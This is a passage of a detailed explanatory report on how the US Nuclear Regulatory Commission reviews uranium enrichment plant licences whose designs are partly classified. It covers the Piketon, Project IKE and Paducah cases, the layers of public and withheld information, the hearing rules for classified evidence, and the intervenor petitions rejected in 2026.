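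Adding the scores is valid only if the steps fail independently. If a faulty scale caused the overfilling, an operator who reweighs the cylinder on the same scale will see nothing wrong, so the weighing deserves no credit. The total then rises from −7 to −6, which still passes, but without the autoclave it would be −3, or about once in 1,000 years. A reviewer looking for a weak analysis should therefore look for causes of failure that two safeguards share, as well as checking the arithmetic.

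USEC's analysis also gave credit for emergency response, assuming that alarms, evacuation and trained operators together reduced harm to workers by a factor of 100 and to the public by a factor of 10. For accidents that released material, USEC applied this credit first because it was general and easy to use. Such round numbers can hide important details, and USEC had to go back to the cases where it relied on limiting the harm and check whether the plant would still meet the rule if one of those safeguards failed.

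### Where the secret design comes in

The cylinder example does not depend on the centrifuges. The cylinders are a standard type, the chemistry is in textbooks, and operators have handled uranium hexafluoride for decades.

A broken centrifuge is different. A rotor that fails at full speed releases a lot of energy, and a reviewer who wants to analyse this may need several facts that could depend on the classified design:

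- how often rotors fail
- whether the debris can break through the casing or damage the next machine
- how much gas each machine holds
- how quickly the plant can isolate a damaged part of the cascade

The public part of the report explains a little of this. The gas in the machines is below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak would at first draw air in instead of letting gas out. The staff also describe devices that isolate the pipes between machines. USEC's accident analysis relied on these devices to limit how much gas could escape, but the public part does not give the amount.

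A company can sometimes avoid relying on secret details by assuming the worst. USEC began its analysis of each accident by ignoring most safeguards and estimating the harm conservatively. If the result met the standard, USEC stopped there. For a broken centrifuge, a company could assume that all the gas in the isolated section escapes, and a reviewer could then accept the result without knowing how the rotor fails. This works only where the worst case is mild. The worst case should often be mild at an enrichment plant, because the gas is thin and most of the uranium at any time is in cylinders. NRC staff ranked the Piketon plant as less hazardous than factories that make reactor fuel.

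To check the details, the staff carried out four reviews at USEC's offices in Piketon, where they looked at parts of the full safety analysis and at supporting information that was not in the summary. They used professional judgment to select accidents covering chemical safety, chain reactions, fire and control systems, and traced each one from beginning to end, checking its causes, likelihood, harm and safeguards. They also looked more broadly across the plant for accidents that USEC had missed.

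On their visits, the staff found accidents missing from USEC's analysis, and the company had to add some involving fire, chemicals and chain reactions. The visits were worth making, but what they turned up also raises doubts about the parts of the plant that the staff did not examine in detail. The staff answered that USEC's method was sound, so if the company applied it properly, it had found all the accidents or would find them as the analysis continued. Relying on the method was reasonable for a plant whose design was unfinished, but it meant that the NRC licensed the plant after examining only a sample of it in detail.

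The staff also recalculated the consequences of five accidents, by hand and with computer simulations. The details are in appendices that the NRC withholds. The ten appendices are marked as containing export-controlled or proprietary information, which is sensitive but unclassified. So the staff were apparently able to write up even the withheld part of their findings without including Restricted Data.

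Orano's 2026 application is divided in a similar way. The public volume describes each system in a few paragraphs and refers to the separate safety analysis summary for details. It gives the output of each production module (925,000 SWU a year) and the number of cascades in each module (12). But it gives the number of centrifuges in each cascade only as "hundreds", so a reader cannot work out the output of a single machine.

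### Who the reviewers are

The staff listed 33 main contributors to the Piketon report, of whom 25 worked for the NRC and eight for contractors. The NRC employees came from four of its offices and covered subjects from fire safety to liability insurance. The list has only one person for the protection of classified matter. It doesn't give the time each person spent, so it shows the range of expertise but not the total effort.

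The contractors worked on subjects that did not require knowledge of the centrifuge. Four people from the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, a research centre in Texas, studied earthquakes and soil. Four from ICF Consulting checked whether USEC had set aside enough money to dismantle the plant. The list includes nobody from a national laboratory.

It also doesn't give anyone's clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, some NRC employees may start work before their L or Q clearance is granted, but they may not see classified information until then. A fire specialist with only an L could review the sprinklers at Piketon but not a Secret drawing of a rotor, even if the fire analysis depended on it. A colleague with a Q would have to check that part.

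The Energy Department analysed USEC's foreign ownership, and the NRC accepted the result under an agreement between the two agencies. The department favoured clearing USEC in 1998 and again in June 2006, three months before NRC staff finished their report.

At a small test cascade on the same site, a 2004 agreement made the department responsible for security until the company introduced uranium gas. The NRC then took over, but the department continued to handle security clearances for personnel. The agencies expected to sign a similar agreement for the full plant. The department owned the site and the buildings, and its officials decided what was classified. The NRC was independent on safety, where its own staff did the analysis, but much less so on secrecy.

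Probably only a few people can do this work, since new enrichment plants are rare and reviewers need a Q clearance to see a Secret design. The presidential order of May 2025 that required the NRC to rewrite its rules also required it to reorganise and cut staff, although it allowed some functions to grow. It is unclear how this has affected the number of people who can review an enrichment design. Meanwhile, the work has increased, with the staff reviewing both the GLE and Orano applications in the summer of 2026.

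### The security programme

The staff review the protection of secrets separately from safety. Section 70.22(m) of the NRC's regulations requires an enrichment company to describe its security programme fully in its application. The programme must meet the standards of Part 95 and protect against theft, unauthorised viewing of classified equipment, and disclosure of classified matter. The rule covers viewing because a visitor could learn something useful just from looking at a machine.

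USEC submitted a security programme in three chapters, covering protection of the uranium, classified matter, and transport. The staff compared the chapter on classified matter with a guide the NRC issued in 1999. They looked at how USEC would use, store, copy, send, move and destroy classified material, and concluded that the plan met Part 95.

USEC had not yet identified a place to keep classified matter, apart from areas that the Energy Department already controlled. The staff accepted the plan anyway, but added a licence condition that barred USEC from handling classified matter at the plant, or letting anyone see it, without the necessary clearances for the people and the place. The NRC also had to inspect the arrangements before USEC received any classified matter under the plan. The condition did not apply to work that the Energy Department had authorised in existing buildings.

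The staff approved a written plan first and left checking the rooms for later, much as they did with the unfinished parts of the plant. The plans can also change after the licence is issued. In July 2023 the NRC approved new plans for the company's sites in Piketon and Oak Ridge and its headquarters in Bethesda, Maryland, mainly because the government had turned its manual for companies that hold classified information into a regulation.

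### Filing the security part late

In 2025 and 2026 the NRC let two companies submit what section 70.22(m) requires after the rest of their applications. According to the NRC's March 2026 notice for the Paducah laser plant, GLE had already received permission to send its environmental report early. The application therefore came in three parts:

| Part | When |
|---|---|
| Environmental report | First version in December 2024, then supplements until June 2025 |
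| Safety and safeguards report | 27 June 2025 |
| Security programme for classified matter | Due by 1 March 2026 |

GLE asked for the extra time on the security programme the day before it filed the safety report. The staff agreed on 23 July 2025 and accepted the application for review on 4 August. Orano's exemption was narrower, covering only the plan for its classified computer systems, and ran until 21 September 2026.

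The exemptions changed only the timing. Both companies still had to submit the missing part, and the staff still had to review it against the same standard. The delay did not put secrets at immediate risk, because a company cannot keep classified material at a new site until the NRC or another agency has cleared the site. GLE already had somewhere to work on its technology, since the NRC notes that it operates a test loop for the laser process near Wilmington, North Carolina.

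Submitting the security programme later mainly affects the schedule. The NRC (2026) announced that it had completed the Paducah review in 16 months, two months early. If GLE used all the time it had, the staff spent the first seven months without the security programme and had nine months left to review it. This would not matter for most safety questions, since the risk of a burst cylinder, for example, doesn't depend on who has access to classified material. But the safety and security reviews overlap in places. Firefighters without clearances may need to enter an area with classified machines, and locked doors can slow an evacuation.

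A late filing could also make it harder for the staff to insist on changes. If they find a problem in the security programme a few months before the planned decision, they can delay the licence or, more easily, add a condition and leave the solution for later. But USEC filed everything together, and the staff still settled part of its security arrangements with a licence condition. Its security programme was also on its fifth revision by August 2006. Filing early evidently doesn't guarantee a finished plan, so the exemptions may have harmed the review less than they appear to.

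The Paducah review was much faster than the one at Piketon, where the staff took 25 months just to get from the application to the safety report. It was even faster than some minor decisions. In February 2023 the Piketon operator asked to hold more of the 19.75% material that its 16 centrifuges would produce. The staff assessed the request in the NRC's *Safety and Security Evaluation Report*, and the NRC approved it in September 2024, 19 months after the request. The Paducah review may have been fast partly because the NRC had already reviewed the same laser process for the plant it licensed at Wilmington in 2012. The NRC has also licensed centrifuges from the same family as Orano's.

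The split filings also affect people who want to object, who have 60 days from the publication of the hearing notice. For Paducah, the notice appeared on 6 March 2026, five days after GLE's deadline for the security programme. For Project IKE, the commissioners approved the order on 7 August, more than six weeks before Orano had to submit its computer security plan, so opponents had to start preparing objections before the application was complete.

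## What does the public see, and what is withheld?

Anyone can download the public version of Orano's application for Project IKE, its planned centrifuge plant at Oak Ridge. Orano left some quantities out of the public version and filed its security plans and classified material separately. The NRC sorts the contents of an application and of its own review into four layers, with different rules on who may read each.

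### The four layers

| Layer | Rule | Who decides | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Section 2.390 of the NRC's regulations, which makes documents public unless an exemption applies | The NRC | Anyone |
| Sensitive unclassified information | The exemptions in section 2.390 | The NRC, often at the company's request | People who need it for their work, and opponents who obtain access for a hearing |
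| Safeguards Information | Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act and sections 73.21 to 73.23 of the regulations | Designated officials, applying a legal definition | People who need it for their duties and qualify under the regulations |
| Classified information | The Atomic Energy Act, the presidential order and Part 95 | Authorised classifiers, using classification guides | People with the right clearance and a need to know |

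Orano cites section 2.390 beside most of its redactions. To keep commercial information from the public, a company marks it and gives the NRC a sworn statement of the harm disclosure would cause. The NRC considers whether the company has kept the information confidential and whether it is available elsewhere. It must also weigh the harm to the company against the public's right to know the basis and effects of the decision. A company doesn't have to make this case for details of how it guards its uranium, protects classified matter or accounts for nuclear material, because the rule already treats them as confidential.

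Safeguards Information covers detailed security measures, such as guards' procedures and weaknesses that a company has not yet fixed. In guidance to a Licensing Board, the NRC (2003) explained that it handled this material more like Confidential information than like trade secrets. Readers didn't need a clearance, but they had to need the information for their duties and hold a listed position. The list included employees and contractors of the company or the government, members of congressional committees, state governors, certified IAEA inspectors and local police who respond to emergencies. A governor who needed a plant's security plan could read it without a clearance, but would need a Q clearance to see a Secret drawing of its centrifuges.

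Under the NRC's guidance, whoever at the agency wrote a document could mark it "official use only", then a common label for sensitive unclassified information. Only section chiefs, more senior staff and specially designated employees could label information as Safeguards Information, and only authorised classifiers could classify it. The least sensitive label was therefore the easiest to apply, which probably encouraged its use. The NRC and its licensees had also found the opposite error, with Safeguards Information appearing in documents meant for the public.

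### What Orano's application contains

Orano Enrichment USA divides the application into 13 chapters. The table covers those that bear most on safety and security.

| Chapter | What a reader can find | What is blank or somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Site, buildings, owners, capacity, and a limit of 750,000 tonnes on natural and depleted uranium | The limit on enriched uranium, and the amount in each building |
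| 3. Safety programme | How Orano looked for hazards | Accident sequences and safeguards, which are in the separate safety analysis summary |
| 4. Radiation protection | Expected doses, with recent figures from Orano's French site | No marked gaps |
| 5. Accidental chain reactions | Computer method, safety margin and main assumptions | Detailed evaluations of individual processes |
| 6. Chemical safety | Exposure limits, assumptions and quantities of minor chemicals | Quantities of uranium hexafluoride, and the whole inventory for outdoor areas |
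| 7. Fire safety | Fire barriers, alarms, sprinklers and the fire brigade's role | The separate fire hazards analysis |
| 8, 12 and 13. Emergencies, material accounting and physical protection | A page or less on each | Separate plans, of which the physical security plan is Safeguards Information |

Orano discloses that one building will hold 4 litres of liquid nitrogen and 2 kilograms of propane. For uranium hexafluoride, which is far more dangerous, it prints empty brackets, presumably because a list showing where the uranium is would help a thief or saboteur.

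One short paragraph covers the classified material. Orano expects to handle centrifuge technology classified as Secret and Confidential Restricted Data. Its staff may see National Security Information about threats to the plant but will not produce or store any.

The public text describes a centrifuge as "a fast rotating cylinder". The plant would have 96 cascades and a total capacity of 7.4 million SWU a year, or about 77,000 SWU per cascade. If the "hundreds" of machines in each cascade means 200 to 999, each machine would produce 77 to 385 SWU a year. A reader can therefore bound a machine's performance within a factor of five, but learns almost nothing from this about how to build one.

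Readers can work out from other public figures that Orano could keep all its depleted uranium on the site until the licence expired. If the plant made 5% fuel at full capacity for the 40 years of the licence, it would produce about 430,000 tonnes of depleted uranium with tails at 0.3%, or 670,000 tonnes at 0.4%, the highest tails level Orano gives. Both amounts are below the 750,000-tonne limit. Orano doesn't say it plans to keep it all there, but people in Oak Ridge might want to ask about it.

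Orano's public application also lists its parent company's owners, including the French state, which holds 90.33%. It reports that in January 2026, after a review, the NRC waived the requirements on foreign ownership, control or influence, in line with its 2012 decision for Areva. The application doesn't include the NRC's reasoning.

### Can a reader check the safety claims?

A reader can check quite a lot about a release of uranium hexafluoride, the only substance at the plant that Orano classes as a chemical of concern. Orano supplies the numerical limits that the NRC's safety rule leaves to the company. It counts an accident as high-consequence if someone outside the plant who breathes the cloud for 30 minutes takes in more than 21 milligrams of uranium, or if the air contains more than 28 milligrams of hydrogen fluoride per cubic metre. Orano's uranium limit is stricter than the rule's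 own limit of 30 milligrams.

Someone doing light work breathes about 0.6 cubic metres of air in half an hour, and would take in about 21 milligrams of uranium if the air contained 35 milligrams per cubic metre. The reaction with moist air produces about a third as much hydrogen fluoride as uranium by weight. The same air would therefore contain about 12 milligrams of hydrogen fluoride per cubic metre, well under its limit, so uranium would reach the high-consequence threshold first.

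The next step is to work out how large a release would produce that concentration. For illustration, this calculation assumes that on a still night a leak of one gram of uranium a second produces about one milligram per cubic metre several hundred metres away. Reaching 35 milligrams would then take 35 grams a second, or 63 kilograms in half an hour, which is about 4% of the uranium in a full product cylinder. Orano names its method for calculating how the cloud spreads and the weather stations whose data it used, so a specialist could replace this assumption with a better one.

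But the specialist would still not know whether 4% of a cylinder could escape. That depends on the accident sequences and safeguards, which Orano leaves to the safety analysis summary. The NRC withheld the list of safeguards for the Piketon plant. So the public can check what counts as serious harm and roughly how large a release would cause it, but has to trust Orano and the NRC on how likely such a release is.

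A reader who knows how chemical plants operate can also challenge Orano's assumptions without seeing any withheld information. For releases inside a building, Orano assumes that the gas mixes evenly through the room at once and that workers leave within ten minutes. A worker next to the leak would breathe more than the average. Orano accepts this, but argues that workers are that close only during tasks such as connecting cylinders, when they must wear respirators. For fires, Orano doesn't count workers' exposure because it assumes that they have already left.

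The radiation chapter is easier to test. Orano expects a worker who handles cylinders to receive about 3 millisieverts a year, against a legal limit of 50. At its Tricastin site in France, the most exposed worker received less than 1 millisievert each year from 2021 to 2023. The estimate therefore looks cautious, although the French figures come from an internal Orano document.

### Chain reactions and the centrifuges

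The chapter on accidental chain reactions uses k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If k is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. Orano calculates k with SCALE, a computer code from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and requires the result plus three standard deviations to stay below 0.95.

To see how far the code might be wrong, Orano used it to model 601 laboratory experiments. It then calculated an upper limit for each group of experiments:

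upper limit = 1 − (error and its uncertainty) − safety margin

The lowest limit was 0.9525, with a safety margin of 0.02, so the error and its uncertainty must have accounted for the other 0.0275 of the gap below 1. More than half of the 0.05 between Orano's design limit and a chain reaction therefore covers known weaknesses in the calculation. A specialist could argue from public information alone that the remaining margin is too thin.

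Elsewhere, Orano adds some caution by analysing most of the plant as if the uranium were enriched to 11%, although its stated limit is 10%. It also generally assumes that any uranium that collects in the equipment has absorbed seven hydrogen atoms for each uranium atom. Hydrogen slows neutrons, which makes fission more likely. Orano shows how it gets the number seven from the reaction of uranium hexafluoride with moisture in leaking air, and a reader needs only school chemistry to follow it.

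The explanation gives much less detail about the centrifuges. Orano writes that a chain reaction among them is "precluded by a probability argument with multiple operational procedure barriers", but does not give the probabilities. The argument may be sound, but a public reader cannot check it. This is one of the few safety claims that depend on how the centrifuges are arranged.

The public text also lets readers catch inconsistencies. In Chapter 1 Orano asks to enrich uranium to as much as 10%, but in Chapters 12 and 13 it describes a plant that stays below 10%. The difference matters because the NRC puts larger quantities of uranium at exactly 10% in a stricter security category. The NRC's August hearing order describes a request for at most 8%. It also mentions re-enriching depleted uranium, whereas in March Orano described only natural uranium as feed. Orano supplemented its application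 in May, which may explain the changes. The safety analysis at 11% would cover any of these limits, but the plant's security arrangements might differ.

### Trusting whoever makes the cuts

The best argument for splitting an application into public and classified layers is that most of what could hurt a neighbour does not depend on the secret part of the plant. Local officials, chemists and fire chiefs can discuss cylinders, wind and evacuation without learning anything useful about rotors. Publishing everything would help other countries copy the machines, while classifying everything would leave the public with no way to question the plant.

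The drawback is that readers have to trust whoever removed the information. Orano, the licence applicant, first decides what to withhold, and the NRC then decides whether to accept it. Some of Orano's redactions look mechanical. Its tables for individual buildings blank out whether the uranium hexafluoride is solid, liquid or gas. This protects nothing, because the process overview describes the form, and a note under one of the same tables mentions solid material in cylinders and liquid in sampling vessels.

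It can also be hard to tell a secret from something Orano has not yet decided. The same note gives the number of cylinders behind one estimate as "TBD". Empty brackets could therefore stand for a sensitive figure or a provisional one, which outsiders would treat very differently. Orano labels some tables as security-related, but gives no explanation beside the blank for the plant's total enriched uranium. The NRC could require companies to label each blank as security-related, commercial or not yet known.

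The cross-references probably matter more than the bracketed blanks. Readers notice a blank in a table, but a sentence that refers to the withheld safety analysis summary looks complete, even though they would need that summary to judge whether a serious accident really is "highly unlikely".

The NRC's published findings, such as those in the 2006 safety evaluation report on the Piketon plant, usually show which regulation applied and that the staff found the proposal acceptable, but not how close the result came to the limit.

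The appendices that the NRC withheld from that report contain sensitive unclassified information, so it is hard to identify a particular conclusion that relied on classified pages. The most likely candidate is the amount of gas that a broken centrifuge would release, which the public text does not give.

The staff could often fill this gap by publishing an upper bound. They could state, for example, that a broken machine would release less than a tenth of the amount that meets the high-consequence threshold. This would reveal little about the machine, and an outsider could compare it with the public limits. It would not help if even the bound was sensitive or the result was too close to the limit. But readers would learn which conclusions had plenty of room for error.

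The NRC plans to publish its safety report on Project IKE, its correspondence with Orano, and the transcripts of any hearing, except for anything it can withhold under section 2.390. The correspondence may be more useful than the report because it can show what the staff found unconvincing before Orano fixed it.

### When the process itself is undisclosed

In all the earlier projects, the public at least knew whether the plant would use centrifuges or lasers. General Matter, an American start-up, has not disclosed its enrichment process. The NRC accepted the company's licence application on 29 October 2026 (Operle, 2026, *Federal agency accepts license application for General Matter’s uranium enrichment operation*). The $1.5 billion plant would stand on Energy Department land at Paducah, where the government's old gaseous diffusion plant operated, and is separate from GLE's laser plant.

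Part 70 requires the safety analysis summary to describe each process well enough for a reviewer to understand how it works. The company must give that description to the NRC, but section 2.390 sets no minimum for the public version, so acceptance does not mean that the public has enough information to understand the plant.

Other requirements make some information public. The NRC publishes its environmental impact statement for each plant, apart from any withheld portions. Assessing a plant's environmental effects is hard without discussing its emissions, waste, water and electricity use, and possible accidents. Section 2.390 also requires the NRC to consider the public's interest when a company asks to protect commercial information, but this does not apply to Restricted Data.

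Orano's application suggests how much a company could leave out. Most of the chemical safety chapter would still make sense without its references to centrifuges, since the exposure limits, the cylinders, the hydrogen fluoride detectors and the spread of a released cloud would stay the same. The chapter on chain reactions would lose more, because its assumption about moisture relies on the high vacuum that centrifuges need.

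General Matter could therefore keep its machine secret and still describe most of the public hazards, but it would have to disclose the chemical form of the uranium. A plant that uses uranium hexafluoride can release a toxic cloud. Some laser methods vaporise uranium metal, which creates molten metal and fire hazards. Chemical methods can use large volumes of acid or solvent. Neighbours and firefighters would need to know which of these to prepare for, even if that helped a competitor rule out some processes.

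Electricity use would narrow the possibilities further. Orano expects its plant to need about 40 megawatts, which works out at roughly 47 kilowatt-hours per SWU. That is typical of centrifuges. The old diffusion plants used about 50 times as much per SWU. If General Matter publishes its capacity and electricity demand, specialists will be able to rule out some processes from those two numbers alone.

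## Can an opponent or a judge test the secret evidence?

Readers of the public version of an enrichment application can't check what is blanked out. In a hearing, though, the NRC's rules for classified evidence, which date from 1976, would let an opponent with a clearance read the secret part and challenge it before judges. No opponent reached that stage at Paducah, and in August 2026 the five commissioners who head the NRC cancelled the hearing in which judges would have received the classified pages.

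### Two kinds of hearing

Until 2026 the NRC met section 193's hearing requirement with two kinds of hearing. In a contested hearing, a Licensing Board rules on specific objections, called contentions, raised by an opponent it has admitted to the case (an intervenor). In an uncontested hearing, a Board checks the rest of the staff's review, even if nobody objects.

The judges have a lighter task in an uncontested hearing. Under the NRC's order of 4 March 2026 for the Paducah plant (CLI-26-3), they would have asked whether the application and the record contained enough information to support a licence, and whether the staff had reviewed the application adequately, without evaluating it afresh themselves. The NRC had set the same test in 2010 for the laser plant at Wilmington. The judges had more power on environmental questions, where they had to weigh the plant's benefits and costs for themselves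 and could refuse the licence or attach conditions.

Only the company and the NRC staff are parties to an uncontested hearing. By that stage the staff have usually concluded that the plant is acceptable, so the judges are the only people taking part who have a reason to look for faults. To help the judges, the March order required the staff to leave out routine matters and focus their testimony on the plant's unique features and on new issues. The staff also had to hand over the whole application, their safety and environmental reports, and the proposed licence. The judges could then ask written questions, and either party could request an oral hearing. States, local governments and tribes had 14 days to submit written statements on any issues they wanted the judges to consider.

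Boards held uncontested hearings for all four enrichment plants that the NRC licensed before Paducah. None of these hearings stopped a licence, but the boards did more than approve the staff's work. For Eagle Rock, in Idaho, which nobody formally opposed, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board (2011) issued separate decisions on different parts of the case.

In an uncontested hearing, judges with security clearances can ask about the classified pages on their own initiative. This is an advantage over a contested hearing, which covers those pages only if an opponent has raised an objection that depends on them.

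### How classified evidence enters a hearing

The rules are in Subpart I of Part 2 of the NRC's regulations. They are meant to protect classified information "with minimum impairment of procedural rights" (eCFR, *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data*, 2026), and they apply to both formal and simplified hearings. Their definition of National Security Information still cites a 1982 presidential order that is no longer in force.

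Suppose an intervenor at a centrifuge plant argues that a broken rotor could wreck the machines beside it and release more gas than the company admits. The company's best evidence against this is a set of casing tests classified Secret.

The company must first try to answer without the classified tests, because every party has a duty to keep classified evidence out of the case where practicable, even if everyone involved has a clearance. It might, for example, assume that a whole section of the cascade empties and show that the release would still be small.

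If that isn't enough, the company files an unclassified notice of intent to use classified evidence. As far as secrecy allows, the notice gives the subject of the evidence, its highest classification level, the stage at which the company expects to need it, and its relevance to the dispute. The NRC staff must file such a notice at the outset if they can already see that they will need classified material. For both Paducah and Project IKE, the staff concluded that they could not avoid using classified material, because the entire application might become part of the record.

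The judges or any party can ask the Commission to name an adviser on classification. The adviser helps them work out what is secret and how to protect it, but has no say in the dispute about the casing.

The company must then make the tests available to the intervenor, its lawyer and anyone else the judges or the Commission think it needs, such as an engineer, provided each has the right clearance. Access covers only the issues in which a party has an interest, so a group that objected only to the plant's water use would have no right to the casing tests. An intervenor can also apply for classified material that nobody has introduced if it shows that it may need the material to prepare its case. The NRC considers a reasonable number of clearance requests, charges for them, and ends the clearances when the case is over.

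If the intervenor has no clearance yet, the judges can take other issues first or suspend the case while investigators check the intervenor's people. A suspension can last more than 100 days only if all parties agree or the judges decide that the longer wait would not be against the public interest.

The company must also write an unclassified statement that describes the secret evidence as accurately and completely as possible, and give it to the judges and every party. For example, the company might write that the casing contained all the debris in every test, without describing the rotor or its speed. The intervenor can suggest changes. If the judges find that the statement covers everything relevant, and that using it would harm neither a party nor the public interest, they exclude the classified test evidence and use the statement instead. If they find the statement inadequate, they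 must record why.

In that case the judges may admit the tests themselves, but only if the company has clearly established that they are relevant and competent evidence and if leaving them out would harm a party or the public interest. When all the evidence is in, the judges review the record again and remove any classified material they can without such harm.

Last, the judges decide how much weight to give the evidence. If the intervenor never had a chance to see the tests, the judges must take into account that it could not rebut them. This rule is probably the most useful protection for an opponent without a clearance, because it shifts some of the disadvantage of secrecy to the side that relies on it. But the rule doesn't specify how much less weight the tests should get, and a judge who finds them convincing may still rely on them.

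The unclassified statement is a weaker protection. The company writes it, and an intervenor who can't see the original can't tell whether a statement that "the casing held" leaves out a test in which it nearly failed. The judges can compare the two versions, so the statement's reliability depends on how well they read the secret one.

### Where the rules stop

An intervenor can argue that the casing might break, but not that its thickness should be public, because the Board is not allowed to reconsider classification decisions.

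Intervenors need the same clearances as the applicant's employees, and anyone who holds classified information for the case may store, copy and work on it only at an NRC-approved site. A citizens' group could not take the casing tests back to its own office. If its written argument discussed the results in detail, the argument would also be classified, and the group would have to write it at an approved site.

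Subpart I gives access to parties, but a group must first become one. To do so, it must show that the plant could harm it or its members and submit at least one admissible contention, normally within 60 days of the hearing notice. The contention must identify which parts of the application the group disputes and why. The March order told anyone who expected to need classified information to contact the NRC immediately about a clearance, but it set no timetable for getting one before the deadline. Someone who suspects a flaw in the secret part of a design therefore has to object to it before reading it. An opponent can instead argue that the application lacks information the law requires, but the company can reply that the information is in the classified volume.

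The Commission can also refuse access outright. It can grant access only if it finds that doing so would not harm the common defence and security. It must refuse if the information came from another agency that objects in writing. That rule probably would not cover a company's own application, but it could cover test data from the Energy Department. If a judge grants access and the NRC staff appeal, the intervenor must wait for the commissioners' decision.

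Even an intervenor who gets a contention admitted has little time. In its order for Project IKE, CLI-26-11, the NRC gave the Board 140 days from the notice to rule on contentions and 315 days to finish the case. That leaves 175 days for evidence, argument and writing a decision. If the judges suspended the case for the full 100 days to wait for a clearance, only 75 days would remain.

### The easier routes

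The NRC treats the other withheld layers differently. Would-be opponents can ask for Safeguards Information and sensitive unclassified information before they file any objection.

| | Sensitive unclassified information | Safeguards Information | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to ask | Within 10 days of the hearing notice | Within 10 days of the hearing notice | No set period, but access is for parties |
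| What to show | Why the public version isn't enough | Why a specific contention needs it, and the expertise to use it | Why the case may require it |
| Check on the person | None, though the NRC may require a nondisclosure agreement | Background check with fingerprints | L or Q clearance |
| Fee | None | $403 per person in August 2026, up from $369 in March | "Reasonable" charge |
| Where to read it | Wherever the conditions of access allow | At a site with adequate protection, which the NRC may inspect, or at an approved location | Only at a site with a facility clearance |

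The NRC staff have ten days to decide whether the person is likely to have standing (the right to take part because the plant could harm them) and needs the information. Anyone they turn down on those grounds has five days to challenge the decision before a judge. For Safeguards Information, the background check comes next. Before the security office finds someone untrustworthy, it must show them the records it considered so that they can correct or explain them.

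The NRC published the Paducah notice on 6 March 2026, so a resident had only ten days, until 16 March, to see it, find an expert, and explain why a particular objection required a document they had never read. The NRC warned that broad requests for Safeguards Information would probably fail, and late requests need a good reason.

The withheld material that is easiest to get may also be the most useful. A neighbour who wants to know how likely a cylinder is to burst would mostly need sensitive unclassified information, such as the accident calculations that the NRC withheld at Piketon. If the NRC agreed to the request, the neighbour could read in confidence much of what the public version leaves out, and would have at least 25 days after receiving it to file an objection. Only someone worried about the enrichment machines would need a security clearance.

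### What the centrifuge cases tested

Opponents of the National Enrichment Facility in New Mexico fought a long contested hearing on questions that required no secrets. In July 2004 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) ruled on three requests to intervene. One came from the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, together with the consumer organisation Public Citizen. As NIRS later summarised them, their admitted contentions included these:

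- The company had no plausible strategy for disposing of its depleted uranium.
- It had underestimated the cost of dismantling the plant.
- It had not adequately described the plant's economic effects.

The Board also referred to the commissioners the question of whether depleted uranium counts as low-level radioactive waste, and in 2005 they ruled that it does. The groups then asked the commissioners to overturn the Board's decisions on disposal. The commissioners took up that request in June 2006, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006), more than two years after the groups first petitioned.

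According to the NRC, the local group Portsmouth/Piketon Residents for Environmental Safety and Security claimed standing in the American Centrifuge Plant case because its members lived near the plant in Piketon. The commissioners agreed that people within a mile might be affected. The Board then rejected all of the group's contentions, so the plant had only an uncontested hearing.

It is unclear whether the NRC has ever cleared an intervenor to read the secret part of an enrichment application. The New Mexico contentions listed above gave it no reason to, because they concerned waste disposal and decommissioning costs, which hardly depend on how a rotor works. It is also unclear how much of the classified material the judges in these two cases examined when they checked the uncontested issues. Subpart I has therefore had little visible testing in the cases where it matters most for an enrichment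 plant, those in which an opponent attacks a safety claim that depends on the machine's design.

### Two petitions at Paducah

The March 2026 order provided for an uncontested hearing at Paducah in any event, and gave opponents until 5 May to request a contested one. Two opponents requested a contested hearing.

Michael McVicker, a small business owner in McCracken County, where the plant would be built, petitioned on 2 May. Three days later the Kentucky Resources Council, a non-profit that gives free legal help on environmental issues, filed on behalf of its member Mark Donham. Donham grew and sold vegetables and managed the produce section of a Paducah grocery. He had lived for more than 45 years in Brookport, Illinois, about 17 miles from the site, and had chaired a citizens' board that advised the Energy Department on cleaning up the old enrichment plant at Paducah. He was worried about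 air pollution, earthquakes and the handling of old uranium cylinders.

The Council's main contention was that the Energy Department had no legal authority to sell GLE the depleted uranium that the plant was meant to process. It relied on a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which called the department's authority "doubtful" under a 1996 law on uranium sales. Department officials believed they had the authority. They estimated that the deal, which covered about 24,300 cylinders, could save more than $2 billion. The Council also challenged the environmental review's use of generic data.

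NRC staff and GLE both asked the Board to reject the petitions. The staff (NRC, 2026) pointed out that people had won standing in earlier enrichment cases because they lived much closer, within a mile at Piketon and at 2.5 and 4.9 miles in New Mexico. They also cited a 1988 NRC study which estimated that a bad accident could cause temporary health effects three to five miles away in unfavourable conditions.

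Global Laser Enrichment went further in its *Answer Opposing Kentucky Resources Council, Inc.'s Request for Hearing* (2026), arguing that enrichment plants pose so little radiological risk to outsiders that the NRC doesn't require them to insure against nuclear liability. That is hard to reconcile with section 193, which makes liability insurance a condition of the licence.

The Board rejected both petitions on 9 July. *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process*, a report by the local public radio station WKMS, quotes the Board's reasons. Donham lived more than three times as far away as anyone the Commission had presumed to be at risk from an enrichment plant, and he had not explained how contamination would reach him. He had not shown that the grocery would sell West Paducah produce in future, or how that produce might affect his health.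 McVicker had not given his address and telephone number, as the rules require.

The Board also ruled every contention inadmissible, including those about the nearby New Madrid earthquake zone, the combined effects of GLE's plant and General Matter's, and contaminated groundwater that construction might disturb. The judges found that the Energy Department's power to sell the uranium was not relevant to any finding the NRC had to make.

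The Board followed the precedents on standing. To explain specifically how a harmful release could travel 17 miles, Donham would have needed to know its likely size, which the NRC withholds. But a toxic cloud thins out a lot over that distance, so Donham would probably have struggled to show standing even with full access. McVicker might have lived close enough, but his contentions would still have failed.

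The ruling on the uranium sale is more debatable. The Council's director, Ashley Wilmes, argued that the uranium was a primary reason to put the plant at Paducah, so the licensing decision should consider whether GLE could legally have it. The Board's answer seems right on safety, because an unlawful sale would not make an autoclave more dangerous. The sale matters more to the environmental balance, where using up the old stockpile counts in the plant's favour. The judges in the uncontested hearing would have had to weigh that benefit for themselves.

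None of the contentions concerned the laser process, so nobody had to ask for a clearance.

### The hearing the judges prepared for

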